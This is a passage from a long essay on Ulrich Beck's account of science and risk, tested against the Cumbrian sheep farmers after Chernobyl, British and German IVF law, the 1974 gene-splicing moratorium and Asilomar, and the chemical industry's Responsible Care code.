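Beck's main example is the environmental movement. Conservation groups had existed since the beginning of industrialization, but they usually asked for small things, such as protecting one wood or one species, and they looked old-fashioned. Beck credits critical biologists in the United States with changing this, above all Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962), about pesticides, sold 100,000 copies in three months, and Barry Commoner, who published *Science and Survival* in 1966. Both wrote for general readers and gave protesters, who had previously objected to one oil spill at a time, a reason to object to a whole way of producing things.

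But this also made the protesters dependent on science in a new way. They could not detect many of the hazards they now worried about without expensive instruments, and some hazards would harm only the grandchildren of the people exposed. So they needed counter-expertise, meaning scientific criticism by experts who do not answer to the technology's makers. Beck suspects that much of the bitterness of people hostile to science comes from knowing they can't do without it.

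Beck thinks hazards have to be "forced on" the sciences from outside (p. 160), by public worry that grows into criticism and perhaps into a movement. In his view, scientists do not take up hazards of their own accord, because every profession protects its favourite problems and its funding, and research into a hazard usually threatens some profession's interests.

Wynne describes a case that fits this claim well. In the 1970s, people who lived near the Sellafield nuclear plant in Cumbria said that too many local children had leukaemia. The operator and the public health authorities rejected this. Environmental groups hired a researcher to check, but the health authority refused access to its data. After a television documentary in 1983, the government set up an inquiry under Sir Douglas Black, which confirmed the excess in 1984 but could not identify a cause. Large research programmes and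 a permanent expert committee followed. Wynne remarks that people afterwards routinely credited Black's committee with discovering the excess.

*Silent Spring* fits less well with Beck's claim that the public has to alarm the scientists. Carson was a marine biologist, and the mass movement came after her book, so Beck's best example of hazards becoming a public issue begins with a scientist alarming the public. Restricting the claim to professions would rescue it. A single scientist may raise the alarm for reasons of her own, but her colleagues will reorganize their work and budgets around it only under pressure.

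When the public demands to know which exposures are tolerable, somebody has to develop the tests, and natural scientists and engineers have found plenty of new work this way. Public criticism of past development thus becomes "the motor of expansion" (p. 161). Beck quotes the sociologist Peter Weingart, who thought that the people eating muesli and carrying natural-fibre bags were forerunners of a more thorough scientific control of nature. They wanted computer models of whole ecosystems, whereas the old conservationists had wanted people to leave nature alone.

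This passage is easy to miss in a book with a reputation for hostility to science. It means that research into a hazard can flourish without slowing the industry that causes it, which may also be true of safety research inside AI companies. In *Risk and Environment as Legitimatory Discourses of Technology*, Wynne (2002) questioned the usual assumption that arguing about risk is a way of criticizing technology. Beck had seen part of the problem sixteen years earlier, though he still put his hopes in criticism.

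### More necessary and less sufficient

Beck calls the main result of reflexive scientization the demonopolization of science. Scientists lose their monopoly on deciding what society will treat as true. Science becomes more necessary for settling a question, but less sufficient.

Beck gives two causes. One is that scholars applied scientific doubt to science itself. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that scientists can never prove a theory but can refute it by experiment. His critics pointed out that when an experiment contradicts a theory, either may be at fault, and scientists have to decide which. Beck thinks nothing was left of the foundation by the time Paul Feyerabend coined the slogan "anything goes".

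The other cause is the number of studies, and it probably matters more in practice. Highly specialized studies often don't even contradict each other, because they are about different things. Suppose a minister has to decide whether to license a weedkiller. She has separate studies of its effects on rats, groundwater and farm incomes. She could not defend a decision without them, but none of them is enough to decide the matter, so she has to combine them herself. Beck says that ministries, companies and the public become "coproducers" of knowledge in this way (p. 157).

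People who use scientific findings also learn to choose among experts. A minister can settle a matter in advance by choosing her advisers, and a company that dislikes a finding can challenge its method with objections that experts have raised against each other. Beck writes that the sciences turn into "self-service shops for financially well endowed customers in need of arguments" (p. 173).

Beck calls the danger feudalization, meaning that knowledge comes to depend on powerful patrons as a medieval tenant did on his lord (pp. 167–168). When there are too many findings to rank on scientific grounds alone, people rank them on other grounds, such as the interests of sponsors or what a government is likely to accept. The obvious case is bought research, which he calls "court science", but he is more worried about honest research. He thinks expectations about how results will be received already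 influence researchers when they decide what to ask, which variables to measure and which causes to suspect. He offers no data for this, but later researchers compared the findings of sponsored and independent studies in several industries, so the claim can at least be tested.

Beck also sees a gain, because people no longer have to accept what an expert tells them and more of them can judge scientific claims. But astrologers and anyone with a prejudice to defend have the same freedom. A person who knows a couple of objections to method can dismiss almost any unwelcome study (p. 169), and success in an argument may depend on an expert's charm or media contacts.

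Beck treats the outcome as open, and he is right that a particular dispute could go either way. But companies seem to have the advantage overall, because they can commission studies to their own specifications, while a resident worried about her well has to hope someone else has already done one.

### Consequences that nobody can calculate

When their work does harm, scientists usually defend themselves by saying that they cannot foresee what other people will do with it, and that they can foresee less every year as science grows more complicated. Beck accepts this but denies that it excuses them. He writes that "the stork does not bring consequences" (p. 170), meaning that people make them.

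Beck's argument depends on the distinction between calculable and estimable consequences (pp. 170–172). A consequence is calculable if someone can work out what will happen and so control it. It is estimable if people can know what kinds of harm are possible and have to weigh them before they act. He thinks modern consequences are becoming less calculable and more estimable. The builder of a waste dump can't say which well it will contaminate or in what year, but she can easily find out that dumps leak. A branch of research now studies side effects, and people in industry know roughly which concentrations of a poison will bring them legal and financial trouble.

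The distinction is useful because it separates two versions of a common excuse. The claim that nobody could have known is usually false, even though often nobody could have known exactly what would happen. When that claim is false, people have to justify going ahead.

Beck also argues that if researchers can guess what a finding would cost a powerful industry, the guess may affect what they investigate and where they stop. The more they take the expected consequences into account, he says, the more firmly they insist that the actual ones are unknowable. He calls this a "lobotomy" of the scientists. His account of their psychology is guesswork, but the incentive he describes is real.

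Beck says that knowledge of side effects is available "in principle", but he overlooks that someone must first have thought of the kind of harm in question. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases were neither poisonous nor flammable. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first suggested in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Even a conscientious manufacturer could not have estimated this harm in 1930, so Beck's argument applies only from 1974 on, when every manufacturer could.

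### Three tests of a science that tames its hazards

Beck argues that scientists already influence society through the way they do research, so he thinks the many critics who wanted them to have more say in how politicians and firms use their results missed the point. Whoever defines how much energy a country "needs", for example, does much to decide whether it will build nuclear plants or save electricity (p. 174). He therefore proposes judging the research itself by whether it removes the causes of a hazard, leaves room to learn from mistakes, and looks at a problem in its context.

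Beck uses illness to illustrate the question of causes. Diabetes, cancer and heart disease can come from stress at work, pollution or bad food. Doctors and governments could try to change these conditions, or doctors could prescribe drugs. Beck grants that both can be done, but says rich countries have almost always chosen drugs, partly because drugs create a market (pp. 175–176). Farming offers a similar choice. If farmers rely on chemicals, researchers have to develop stronger ones, study the damage they do, set limits and then test those limits on animals, and the police have to deal with the protests. If farmers rotate their crops to control weeds and keep the soil fertile, they also need research, but on soils and crop cycles.

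The test works well for finding out who profits from a problem, but it is too simple as a rule for research. Many cancers have no cause that anyone knows how to remove, and a child with type 1 diabetes needs insulin whatever the family eats. Beck also doesn't say whether crop rotation would produce as much food at the same price, which a government would want to know before choosing.

The test of learning starts from what Beck regards as the best-confirmed theory there is, that human beings make mistakes (p. 177). A technology is tolerable if people can make mistakes with it, notice them and change course. Where a single error could mean catastrophe, the operators have to claim that they will not make one, and their claims of safety become more insistent as the danger increases. They then can't easily admit small errors, so they lose the chance to learn from them.

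Beck's example is nuclear power, which commits people to guarding waste for so long that nobody can be sure the words on the warning signs will keep their meaning. It also requires social controls, which critics had summed up in the phrase "authoritarian nuclear state". Beck thinks decentralized forms of energy would leave the future open. He wants societies to choose technologies whose side effects they can undo once they discover them.

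This is the most original of the tests, and it applies well beyond reactors. Its result can depend on whether it is applied to a technology or to the technology's consequences. A country can close a coal-fired power station in a day, so coal power itself is far easier to revise than nuclear power. But the carbon dioxide from the station stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so the test may not favour coal when applied to consequences. Beck's wording, about revoking side effects discovered later, supports applying it to consequences.

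Beck illustrates the test of context with the chain from toxic waste to drinking water to medicine (p. 178). He blames this chain on the division of scientific labour. The narrower each specialist's field, the more of the consequences fall outside it, and the more natural it seems that nobody foresaw them. He would keep specialists, but wants some of them to specialize in the points where problems pass from one field to the next.

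Wynne describes research by the Dutch sociologist Jan Douwe van der Ploeg on what can happen when plant breeders ignore the context. Potato growers in the Andes chose seed to suit particular plots, which differed in soil, altitude and exposure to wind, and adjusted their choices over the years. The breeders instead defined an ideal potato, found out on experimental stations what it needed, and expected farmers to supply the right amounts of nitrogen and water at the right times. The crop could fail if a farmer got only the timing wrong. Within three or four years the new varieties gave poor yields even by the scientists' own standards.

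Beck would have recognized the mistake, but it was the farmers who understood the context, and learning from them did not require a new kind of science. Beck admits near the end of the chapter that he has illustrated the possibility of a better science more than he has proved it (p. 180), and farmers hardly appear in his illustrations.

### What the sheep farmers knew

Wynne based his main objection to Beck on the case of the Cumbrian hill farmers and the caesium from Chernobyl. He and his colleagues interviewed the farmers at length, and he published the case in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) before using it to criticise Beck.

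At first, officials and scientists said the fallout would have no effect in Britain. On 20 June 1986 the agriculture minister suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, but said the ban would last about three weeks. Scientists expected rain to wash the caesium off the grass and into the soil, which would bind it chemically. The sheep would then take in no more, and because they lose half their caesium in about twenty days, the levels in their bodies would soon fall.

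They did not fall, and after three weeks the government extended the ban indefinitely. Over the next two years the scientists worked out what had gone wrong. They had based their model on alkaline clay, but the Cumbrian fells have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up through its roots and the sheep ate it again. Earlier researchers had studied the erosion of peat and how deep substances sank in it, but not its chemistry. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne published his article, and the government lifted the last British restrictions only in 2012.

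Meanwhile, the scientists kept advising farmers to hold on to their lambs a little longer. Farmers who waited ran short of grass and could miss the deadline for compensation, while those who sold had to mark the animals with dye and accept collapsed prices. Some experts thought the sheep could eat straw instead of grass, but one farmer told the interviewers he had never heard of a sheep that regarded straw as food.

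Wynne's clearest evidence comes from an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts of it on several plots, fenced sheep into each and planned to compare the readings. The farmers told them it would not work because hill sheep are used to roaming over open land and would lose condition if fenced in, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists carried on, and later quietly gave up the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. As Wynne points out, the farmers' objection came from specialist knowledge about how to do the science, not a feeling about risk.

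Wynne therefore objects that in Beck's *Risk Society*, lay people suffer from hazards, protest against them and choose between experts, but rarely know anything that experts do not. The criticism is fair on this point, because Beck says outright that lay protest depends on counter-science (p. 162). Wynne adds that scientific advice contains assumptions about how people live, for instance that one farm is much like another, and that the farmers resented outsiders imposing these assumptions on them as facts.

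The dispute over the source of the caesium shows how much of Beck's view still holds. The farmers who suspected Sellafield had some reason to, since a fire at the plant had released caesium in 1957. The scientists replied that the isotopes proved the caesium came from Chernobyl. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old material contains little of it. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about twelve to one in typical Sellafield emissions. Scientists later admitted that only about half the caesium in typical samples had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest appeared to come from Sellafield and old weapons tests. The farmers had been partly right, but they could not have proved it because they had no laboratory. One farmer compared the situation to getting an injection from a doctor, with whom you can't very well argue.

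Both men therefore describe something real. People need instruments to detect caesium and trace its source, and anyone without instruments depends on someone who has them. But people who work in a place may know better than any laboratory scientist how animals, land and neighbours will behave there. Wynne does not claim that lay knowledge is superior or even equal to scientific knowledge. His case also supports two of Beck's tests, because the scientists applied a narrow result outside its context and then kept up a show of certainty that made it harder to learn.

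In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) re-examine the sheep farmers and sort expertise by what people can do with it instead of by their qualifications. Someone with contributory expertise knows enough to add to the science of a subject. The farmers had this expertise in the behaviour of hill sheep, so it is misleading to call them laymen, but they did not have it in isotope ratios. The argument can therefore support more public involvement in one dispute and less in another, which seems better than a general verdict for or against local knowledge.

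A general verdict would need better evidence. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that researchers have repeatedly found local knowledge to be more sensitive to local realities, and that they now favour such cases for study. Cases in which the experts were right and local people wrong make less interesting articles, so the published cases may not be representative. Darrin Durant has also complained that Wynne credits lay people with the capacity to reflect but denies it to experts. Wynne (2008) replied in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*. The Cumbrian scientists did eventually revise their model, though slowly and ungraciously, and they were the only ones who worked out the chemistry of peat.

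Wynne suggests that much the same loss of faith in modern institutions might have happened whether or not the physical hazards were real, which goes further than the Cumbrian sheep case justifies. He thinks people judge an institution by how it behaves towards them, and that Beck gives too much weight to dangers "out there". Times Higher Education's *Patronising Joe Public* draws a similar contrast with Beck and Giddens in discussing official dishonesty about mad cow disease. Dishonesty certainly made both affairs worse, but in Cumbria there would have been no ban, advice or quarrel if the sheep had not contained caesium.

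### The charge of relativism

Wynne thinks Beck trusts science too much. Other readers think he trusts it too little, and Beck gave them good reason. On page 166 he says that science has become an activity without truth, having lost it "as a schoolboy loses his milk money". He writes that facts are answers to questions that scientists could have asked differently, and that a different computer or institute would produce a different reality.

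If Beck means this literally, he undermines his own book, because the poison in mothers' milk, the dying forests and the leaking dump are all findings of scientists with computers and institutes. A chemical company could quote page 166 and say that its own institute has found a different reality, in which the milk is safe. *'(World) risk society' or 'new rationalities of risk'?*, a critical discussion of Beck's theory, traces many of the theory's difficulties to this ambiguity, since he treats risk both as something society constructs and as something that really exists.

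One can defend the weaker claim that any scientific result may be wrong without claiming that no result is better than any other. Popper held the first view and spent much of his career arguing against the second. Beck's argument from the philosophy of science supports only the first. A failed experiment may be the fault of the apparatus, so scientists have to use judgement, but they can also check the apparatus. Beck seems to know this, since he writes elsewhere that his criticism does not rule out objective findings (p. 170), and that exposing the irrationality of present science would no more end science than the refutation of Newton ended physics (p. 181).

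The Cumbrian case shows how far the weaker version applies. The farmers watched scientists pick sampling spots more or less arbitrarily and saw readings change depending on how someone held the monitor against a sheep. None of that uncertainty appeared in the official statements. So the figures depended on human choices, as Beck says. Yet the government, the industry and the scientists all had reason to want the readings to fall within three weeks, and the readings stayed high for years. Scientists' choices about how to measure therefore only partly determine the result.

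On this reading, chapter 7 is consistent and page 166 is a polemical exaggeration. Beck also needs the weaker reading for his remedy, because protecting critics is pointless if their criticism cannot be more accurate than what they criticize.

### Critics inside the profession

Near the end of chapter 8 (pp. 234–235), Beck calls for protected criticism within firms and professions as a remedy. He expects to find critics there because, in his account of primary scientization, members of a profession already have doubts about their work and discuss them among themselves. He wants the rest of society to hear those doubts too.

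Beck says institutions should protect rival assessments of a technology, alternative ways of practising a profession, open discussion within organizations about the consequences of their work, and the doubts that people now suppress. He writes that outsiders can understand and judge what is coming out of the laboratory only when "medicine opposes medicine" and nuclear physics opposes nuclear physics. In ordinary peer review, colleagues ask whether a finding is correct. Beck also wants them to argue, in front of people from other disciplines, about whether the next step is wise before anyone takes it. He thinks such criticism would help governments too. A health minister trying to control costs would be in a stronger position if an effective alternative medicine could challenge the usual treatments with good arguments.

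The alternative medicine in that example has to be effective, and somebody has to test whether it is. Beck's remedy, a legal right to criticize, does not fund that research. It is also vulnerable to the feudalization he describes. If rich customers can pick the findings that suit them, they can also pick the critics, and encourage a protected minority of experts whose doubts are convenient. Tobacco companies had been financing doubt about the dangers of smoking since the 1950s. Beck wants professionals to disagree in public so that others can spot a hazard in time, but a manufacturer can use the same disagreement as a reason to delay action.

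Beck could answer that secrecy is worse, and he is surely right about hazards that only insiders know about. Protection would have to come with money that the industry does not control and access to the industry's data, neither of which Beck mentions. The researcher who looked into leukaemia at Sellafield never got such access.

He also does not say what happens when the whole profession shares a mistake. In the summer of 1986, a government scientist who knew about the chemistry of peat might have spoken up if the law had protected him, but there is no sign that any such person was being silenced. The farmers who predicted that the bentonite experiment would fail had already spoken up, but they were not members of the profession, so a right to dissent within it would not have helped them.

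## Case histories: test-tube babies and gene splicing

Beck thought no profession was better protected from outside interference than medicine. He makes it the extreme case in his argument about sub-politics (pp. 204–212) and takes most of his evidence from in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize a woman's eggs in a laboratory and transfer the embryos to her womb. The technique was a few years old when he wrote. Parliaments have since passed laws on it and historians have studied the archives, so his account can be compared with what happened. Gene splicing is a useful second case because the scientists themselves raised the alarm.

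### Medicine as its own parliament

IVF moves only the first two or three days of an embryo's development outside the body, but Beck saw that this could have large consequences. Doctors use hormones to make the ovaries produce several eggs at once, so a clinic may have more embryos than it transfers. It can freeze the extra embryos or give them to researchers, and they can also be tested for hereditary diseases and discarded if they fail. Beck's unease shows when he writes that science would gain long-desired "experimental objects" and adds in brackets that language fails.

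His main question, though, is how a few specialists could change what it means to be a parent without the public's consent, in countries where officials check the legality of almost everything else. By his count, Germany alone registered more than 70 test-tube births from 1978 to 1982, and by early 1984 there had been over 500, with more than 600 children.

These figures are doubtful. DW's *Test-tube adult* (2012) reports that the first German IVF baby, a boy called Oliver, was born in Erlangen on 16 April 1982, so all 70 births would have to fall in the last eight and a half months of that year. Around 1985 the total for Europe, the United States, Japan and Australia was only about 1,000 babies, so Beck may have mistaken international figures for German ones. His argument holds even if the figures are wrong, because it depends only on the numbers rising quickly before anyone had voted.

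Beck attributes the power of doctors to three conditions (pp. 209–210). A profession has to control research, which produces new methods, and training, which passes its standards on to the next generation. Its members also have to apply their knowledge in organizations that the profession itself runs, which is the hardest condition to meet. Nurses and social workers do not control the research they depend on. Engineers apply their findings under a company's standards, and social scientists mostly don't get to apply theirs. Only doctors have the clinic, where they can develop a treatment, teach it and use it on patients.

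The clinic both makes the rules and carries them out, as management does in a company. Even a judge ruling on malpractice must ask other doctors what good practice is. Doctors can also change the categories that everyone else reasons with. For example, once machines could keep a heart beating after the brain had failed, somebody had to decide again when a person is dead.

Timing further weakens outside criticism. Before the first IVF birth, nobody could study the technique's effects on children or families, so objectors could only speculate. The more radical the step, the more speculative they sounded. Beck says that if politics worked this way, parliaments would debate laws after they had taken effect.

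Medicine is his main example of how people in sub-politics can have more influence than they are aware of (p. 212), since the effects on family life fall outside a geneticist's job. He doesn't accuse doctors of seeking power over anyone.

### The funders who refused

The early history of IVF does not seem to fit Beck's account, which treats the medical profession as if it acted as one body. In 1971 Robert Edwards, a Cambridge physiologist, and Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, asked the Medical Research Council, then the main British funder of medical research, for long-term support. Johnson, Franklin and colleagues (2010), in *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support*, report that the council declined on ethical grounds and kept to that policy throughout the 1970s. The two men carried on with private money, and Louise Brown was born in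 July 1978.

Other doctors were not much friendlier. According to *How Did We Get Here?*, the Progress Educational Trust's account of a lecture by the obstetrician Peter Braude, even the British Medical Association considered embryo experiments "unprofessional". In Germany, Siegfried Trotnow, the doctor responsible for the Erlangen birth, met considerable resistance from experts in his field.

So IVF escaped public control even more completely than Beck suggests, since a public body had reviewed the work and objected to it without effect. But the case weakens his explanation. Edwards and Steptoe had neither the profession's research money nor its approval. They had a laboratory, a clinic, a donor and patients who wanted children, and no law required them to ask anybody else. The fact that nobody had a veto seems to have mattered more than the organized power of the profession, which could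 not have stopped them either.

### What Parliament did in Britain

The British government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock in July 1982, four years after Louise Brown's birth. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) opens with a diagnosis close to Beck's, that many people felt events were moving too fast for anyone to absorb their implications. Beck's book came out two years later, too early for him to know what would become of the committee's advice.

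Only six of the sixteen members were doctors. The others included lawyers, social workers, a theologian and an embryologist. Three groups of members added formal dissents to the report on surrogacy and embryo research. The majority wanted to allow embryo research only under licence and to make unlicensed use of embryos a crime. They also proposed that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization.

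The 14-day limit is a good test of Beck's claim that politicians can regulate medicine only in terms that medicine supplies. At about day 15 an embryo develops the primitive streak, a first visible structure that marks the start of its individual development, and after that stage it can no longer split into identical twins. The committee took this marker from embryology. The British Medical Association had also suggested 14 days, while the obstetricians' own college had asked for 17. But the members said openly that there was no single biological stage at which research had to stop. They fixed a precise limit because they thought the public needed one. The decision to set a limit was a moral one, although the possible limits came from science.

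It took another six years to turn this into law. Before Parliament had settled the rules, the profession began to license itself through a Voluntary Licensing Authority, founded by the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The archive catalogue AIM25 dates its founding to March 1985.

Parliament nearly decided the other way. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned all embryo research and required a minister's authority for every IVF fertilization. By then the Medical Research Council had changed its mind and was funding two programmes of embryo research, including one Braude worked on, that the bill would have made illegal. He and other scientists sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night, writing briefs for MPs who wanted to soften or defeat the bill, and its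 opponents finally prolonged the debate until it ran out of time. Progress Educational Trust grew out of that lobby, so its history tells the story from the winning side, but the vote is on record. The scientists had to lobby to keep their research legal, so they did not have the "free pass" that Beck describes.

Members of both houses could still have voted to prohibit embryo research in 1990. The government's bill contained two versions of the main clause, one allowing the research and one prohibiting it, and the parties mostly let members vote as they liked. Prohibition became harder to support when, during the debates, doctors at the Hammersmith Hospital in London announced births from embryos they had tested for inherited disease before transfer. Braude calls their case "hard to vote against". This is the mechanism Beck describes, in which doctors settle a question through their work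 in the clinic before the legislature decides it.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and the licensing authority it created began work in 1991. Creating or using an embryo outside the body without a licence is a crime, and the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* mentions prison terms of up to ten years. Cave (2023) notes in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)* that the authority has outlived several proposals to abolish or merge it. Like German drug licensing, the authority has worked without the control centre that Beck thought such schemes would need.

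### Germany's penal law

West Germany's doctors also acted before the legislature, issuing rules on reproductive medicine through their national association in 1984. The legislature later went much further than the doctors wanted. While the bill was still a draft, the country's main research funder and the Max Planck Society objected to its criminal penalties. The Scientist's *German Groups Fight IVF Bill* quotes their warning that an unconditional ban on creating embryos for research would end embryo experiments in the Federal Republic.

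The Bundestag passed the ban anyway, in the *Act for Protection of Embryos* (1990). A doctor can go to prison for up to three years for fertilizing an egg for any purpose except making the woman it came from pregnant. The same penalty covers egg donation, IVF for a surrogate mother and transferring more than three embryos in one treatment cycle. The maximum is five years for cloning a human being or altering the genes of human egg or sperm cells.

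Those last two provisions are the best evidence against Beck in this history. They took effect on 1 January 1991, before Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, and before the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first genome-edited babies in 2018. Nobody can say whether the law prevented anything, since other countries have not produced a cloned child either, but legislators were plainly not reacting to a decision that somebody else had already taken.

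Doctors still kept some of their power. Section 9 allows only physicians to perform IVF, so the legislature wrote Beck's third condition into law. On testing embryos for genetic defects, a doctor acted first and parliament followed. In 2006 a Berlin gynaecologist who had done such tests reported himself to the prosecutors to find out whether he had broken the law. The Federal Court of Justice acquitted him in 2010, and a year later the Bundestag voted to allow the tests in limited cases.

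The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, reports that experts now find the Act out of date because it consists only of prohibitions and penalties. An early law has this drawback because lawmakers have to guess what people will want to do and what they will come to think of it. Warnock's committee had warned of the dangers of legislating too fast where the public had not reached a consensus.

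The two laws don't refute Beck on IVF as a treatment, but they show he was wrong about what doctors and researchers could do next. British doctors had been using IVF for twelve years when Parliament legislated, and German doctors for more than eight, and neither legislature seriously considered taking it away from couples who were waiting for it. Griesinger (2020), in *Is progress in clinical reproductive medicine happening fast enough?*, puts the number of IVF children at more than eight million. But Britain licensed embryo research in the same year that Germany made it a crime, so the technology itself did not determine what the law allowed.

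Beck was wrong to assume that legislatures would always respond late to new technology. A legislature that responds late to one invention can learn from it what is coming and act early on the next. It also helped that embryos, unlike the office computer, already had organized defenders, who had been fighting over abortion since the 1960s and knew how to get a bill debated.

### Scientists call a halt

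In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out, and he postponed the experiment.

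In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not have in nature. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The request had no legal force, but laboratories appear to have followed it.

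The leaders of gene splicing stopped their own most promising work before most of the public had heard of it and before anyone had shown that it could hurt people. This is awkward for Beck's theory of science, according to which outsiders have to make the professions acknowledge hazards. Carson's case is easier to fit to the theory, because she could be seen as a lone scientist who alarmed the public.

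The moratorium lasted until a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, attended by about 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists (Greenfieldboyce, 2025). They agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Risky work would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. Alexander Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that concern about the dangers had brought people there, but that most of them were "worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

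The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories with NIH funding had to follow the guidelines, but privately funded companies did not. Over the next two years members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend them to companies, but none passed. By the end of the decade the NIH was loosening its rules, because experience had made the early fears look exaggerated.

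### What the organizers left out

The agenda at Asilomar was the safety of experiments. The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch (2025) quotes, wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". It excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified crops and chooses historians who suit its position, but there is little doubt that the meeting excluded these topics.

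Susan Wright, who wrote a history of the early regulation of gene splicing, goes further. In an email that Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* reproduces, she calls Asilomar an inherently political event, meant to support an earlier NIH decision to develop voluntary controls. She argues that Berg and his fellow organizers had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda. Wright belongs to Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter control of laboratories, and her claim that the organizers needed to leave these uses out is harder to prove than the omission itself.

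The omission of weapons looks worst in hindsight. Matthew Cobb of the University of Manchester also says that the organizers left weapons out deliberately. The Soviet Union was then building a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs, although it had signed the treaty banning biological weapons. A meeting of biologists in California could not have stopped it. But the organizers decided for everybody that the meeting would discuss whether the work was safe to do in the laboratory, and not the much larger question of what people would do with it.

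Keeping the agenda narrow had some merit, because 150 people could agree in four days on which experiments needed a sealed laboratory but would never have agreed on whether anyone should alter human genes. The narrow agenda produced working rules within sixteen months. But Beck's point about energy "needs" applies here too, because whoever frames the question partly decides the answer.

The 1975 meeting had a narrow agenda and an equally narrow guest list. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, a historian of genetic engineering notes that few women took part and that virtually all the participants were white. People who lived near the laboratories had no delegates either, though they would have been exposed early if a bacterium had escaped.

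*Taking responsibility*, an essay on Asilomar's legacy from the conference's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, judges the whole model more harshly. It argues that scientists who govern themselves may win public acquiescence and keep their autonomy for a while, but that they have eventually bred distrust. This is plausible, though the distrust is hard to trace to one conference. Europeans who refused genetically modified food in the 1990s had just watched their governments mishandle mad cow disease, and probably few of them had the 1975 meeting in mind.

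The organizers of the anniversary meeting tried to improve on the 1975 one by inviting a broader group and putting biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms and artificial intelligence on the programme (Science History Institute, *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*). About 75 people began by throwing sand into a pit on the beach to symbolically bury the old conference, according to a news report cited by the Center for Genetics and Society (2025). The organizers describe what followed as dialogue and debate. Wider participation made the discussion fairer, but the 1975 meeting had led to rules that laboratories had to obey.

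### The residents of Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier kinds of gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed it, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. That summer the city council held public hearings, asked for a pause in such experiments and appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom worked in the field. The members included a nurse, an engineer and a businessman who had sold heating oil.

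The board's members spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended letting the research go ahead with a few safeguards beyond those of the NIH, and in February the council made their recommendations law for everyone in the city, including companies. Elected politicians had taken up the question before the laboratory opened, and they had the power to refuse. The board also met the hardest of Beck's conditions for a round table, because the decision was still open while its members deliberated.

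The residents' verdict disappointed people on both sides who had expected frightened laymen to ban the work. The residents had heard the experts contradict each other, and most of the scientists could accept their decision. Cambridge later became one of the world's centres of biotechnology. But Harvard, like the builder of a reactor, needed a particular site, so the council had a project it could delay. If the university had wanted to run the same experiments on equipment it already owned, Vellucci might have learned of them only after they were published in a journal.

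### How far two cases can go

The German ban on cloning and the letter of 1974 show that law does not always lag behind technology and that scientists sometimes raise an alarm unprompted, but both come from unusual cases. Beck picked IVF because it was extreme, and people remember Asilomar because scientists so rarely stop their own work. Both cases also belong to biology, where questions about life and its creation attract churches, ethicists and members of parliament. No committee of inquiry examined the cash machine, and historians are unlikely to write case histories of technologies that prompted no inquiry.

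Asilomar is weaker evidence for self-regulation than its fame suggests. The feared epidemic never came, but if the experiments were mostly harmless, it would not have come under careless rules either. Unusual conditions also helped the moratorium. The field was small, most of its American members depended on one funder, and there was hardly any industry to lose money. Genentech, the first well-known gene-splicing company, opened in April 1976, more than a year after the meeting. Comparisons between 1974 and the pauses at AI labs in 2026 have to allow for this difference, since the biologists stopped before investors had put billions into continuing the work.

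## Measured results: industries that police and study themselves

Researchers can compare American chemical firms that promised to regulate themselves with firms that didn't. They can't make a similar comparison for the biologists who stopped splicing genes in 1974. In 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership, but most chemical firms did not belong to the association. Since 1987 the government had required all but the smallest plants to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, so researchers could check whether members reduced their releases faster than other firms.

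### A velvet glove

The chemical industry needed to repair its reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. An accident at one firm therefore hurt more careful firms too, which gave them a reason to want the whole industry to improve.

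Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices, but these specified actions rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting an amount, and King and Lenox note that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One board member described the approach as gentle, with no threat of punishment behind it. The association had never expelled a company for failing to comply, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

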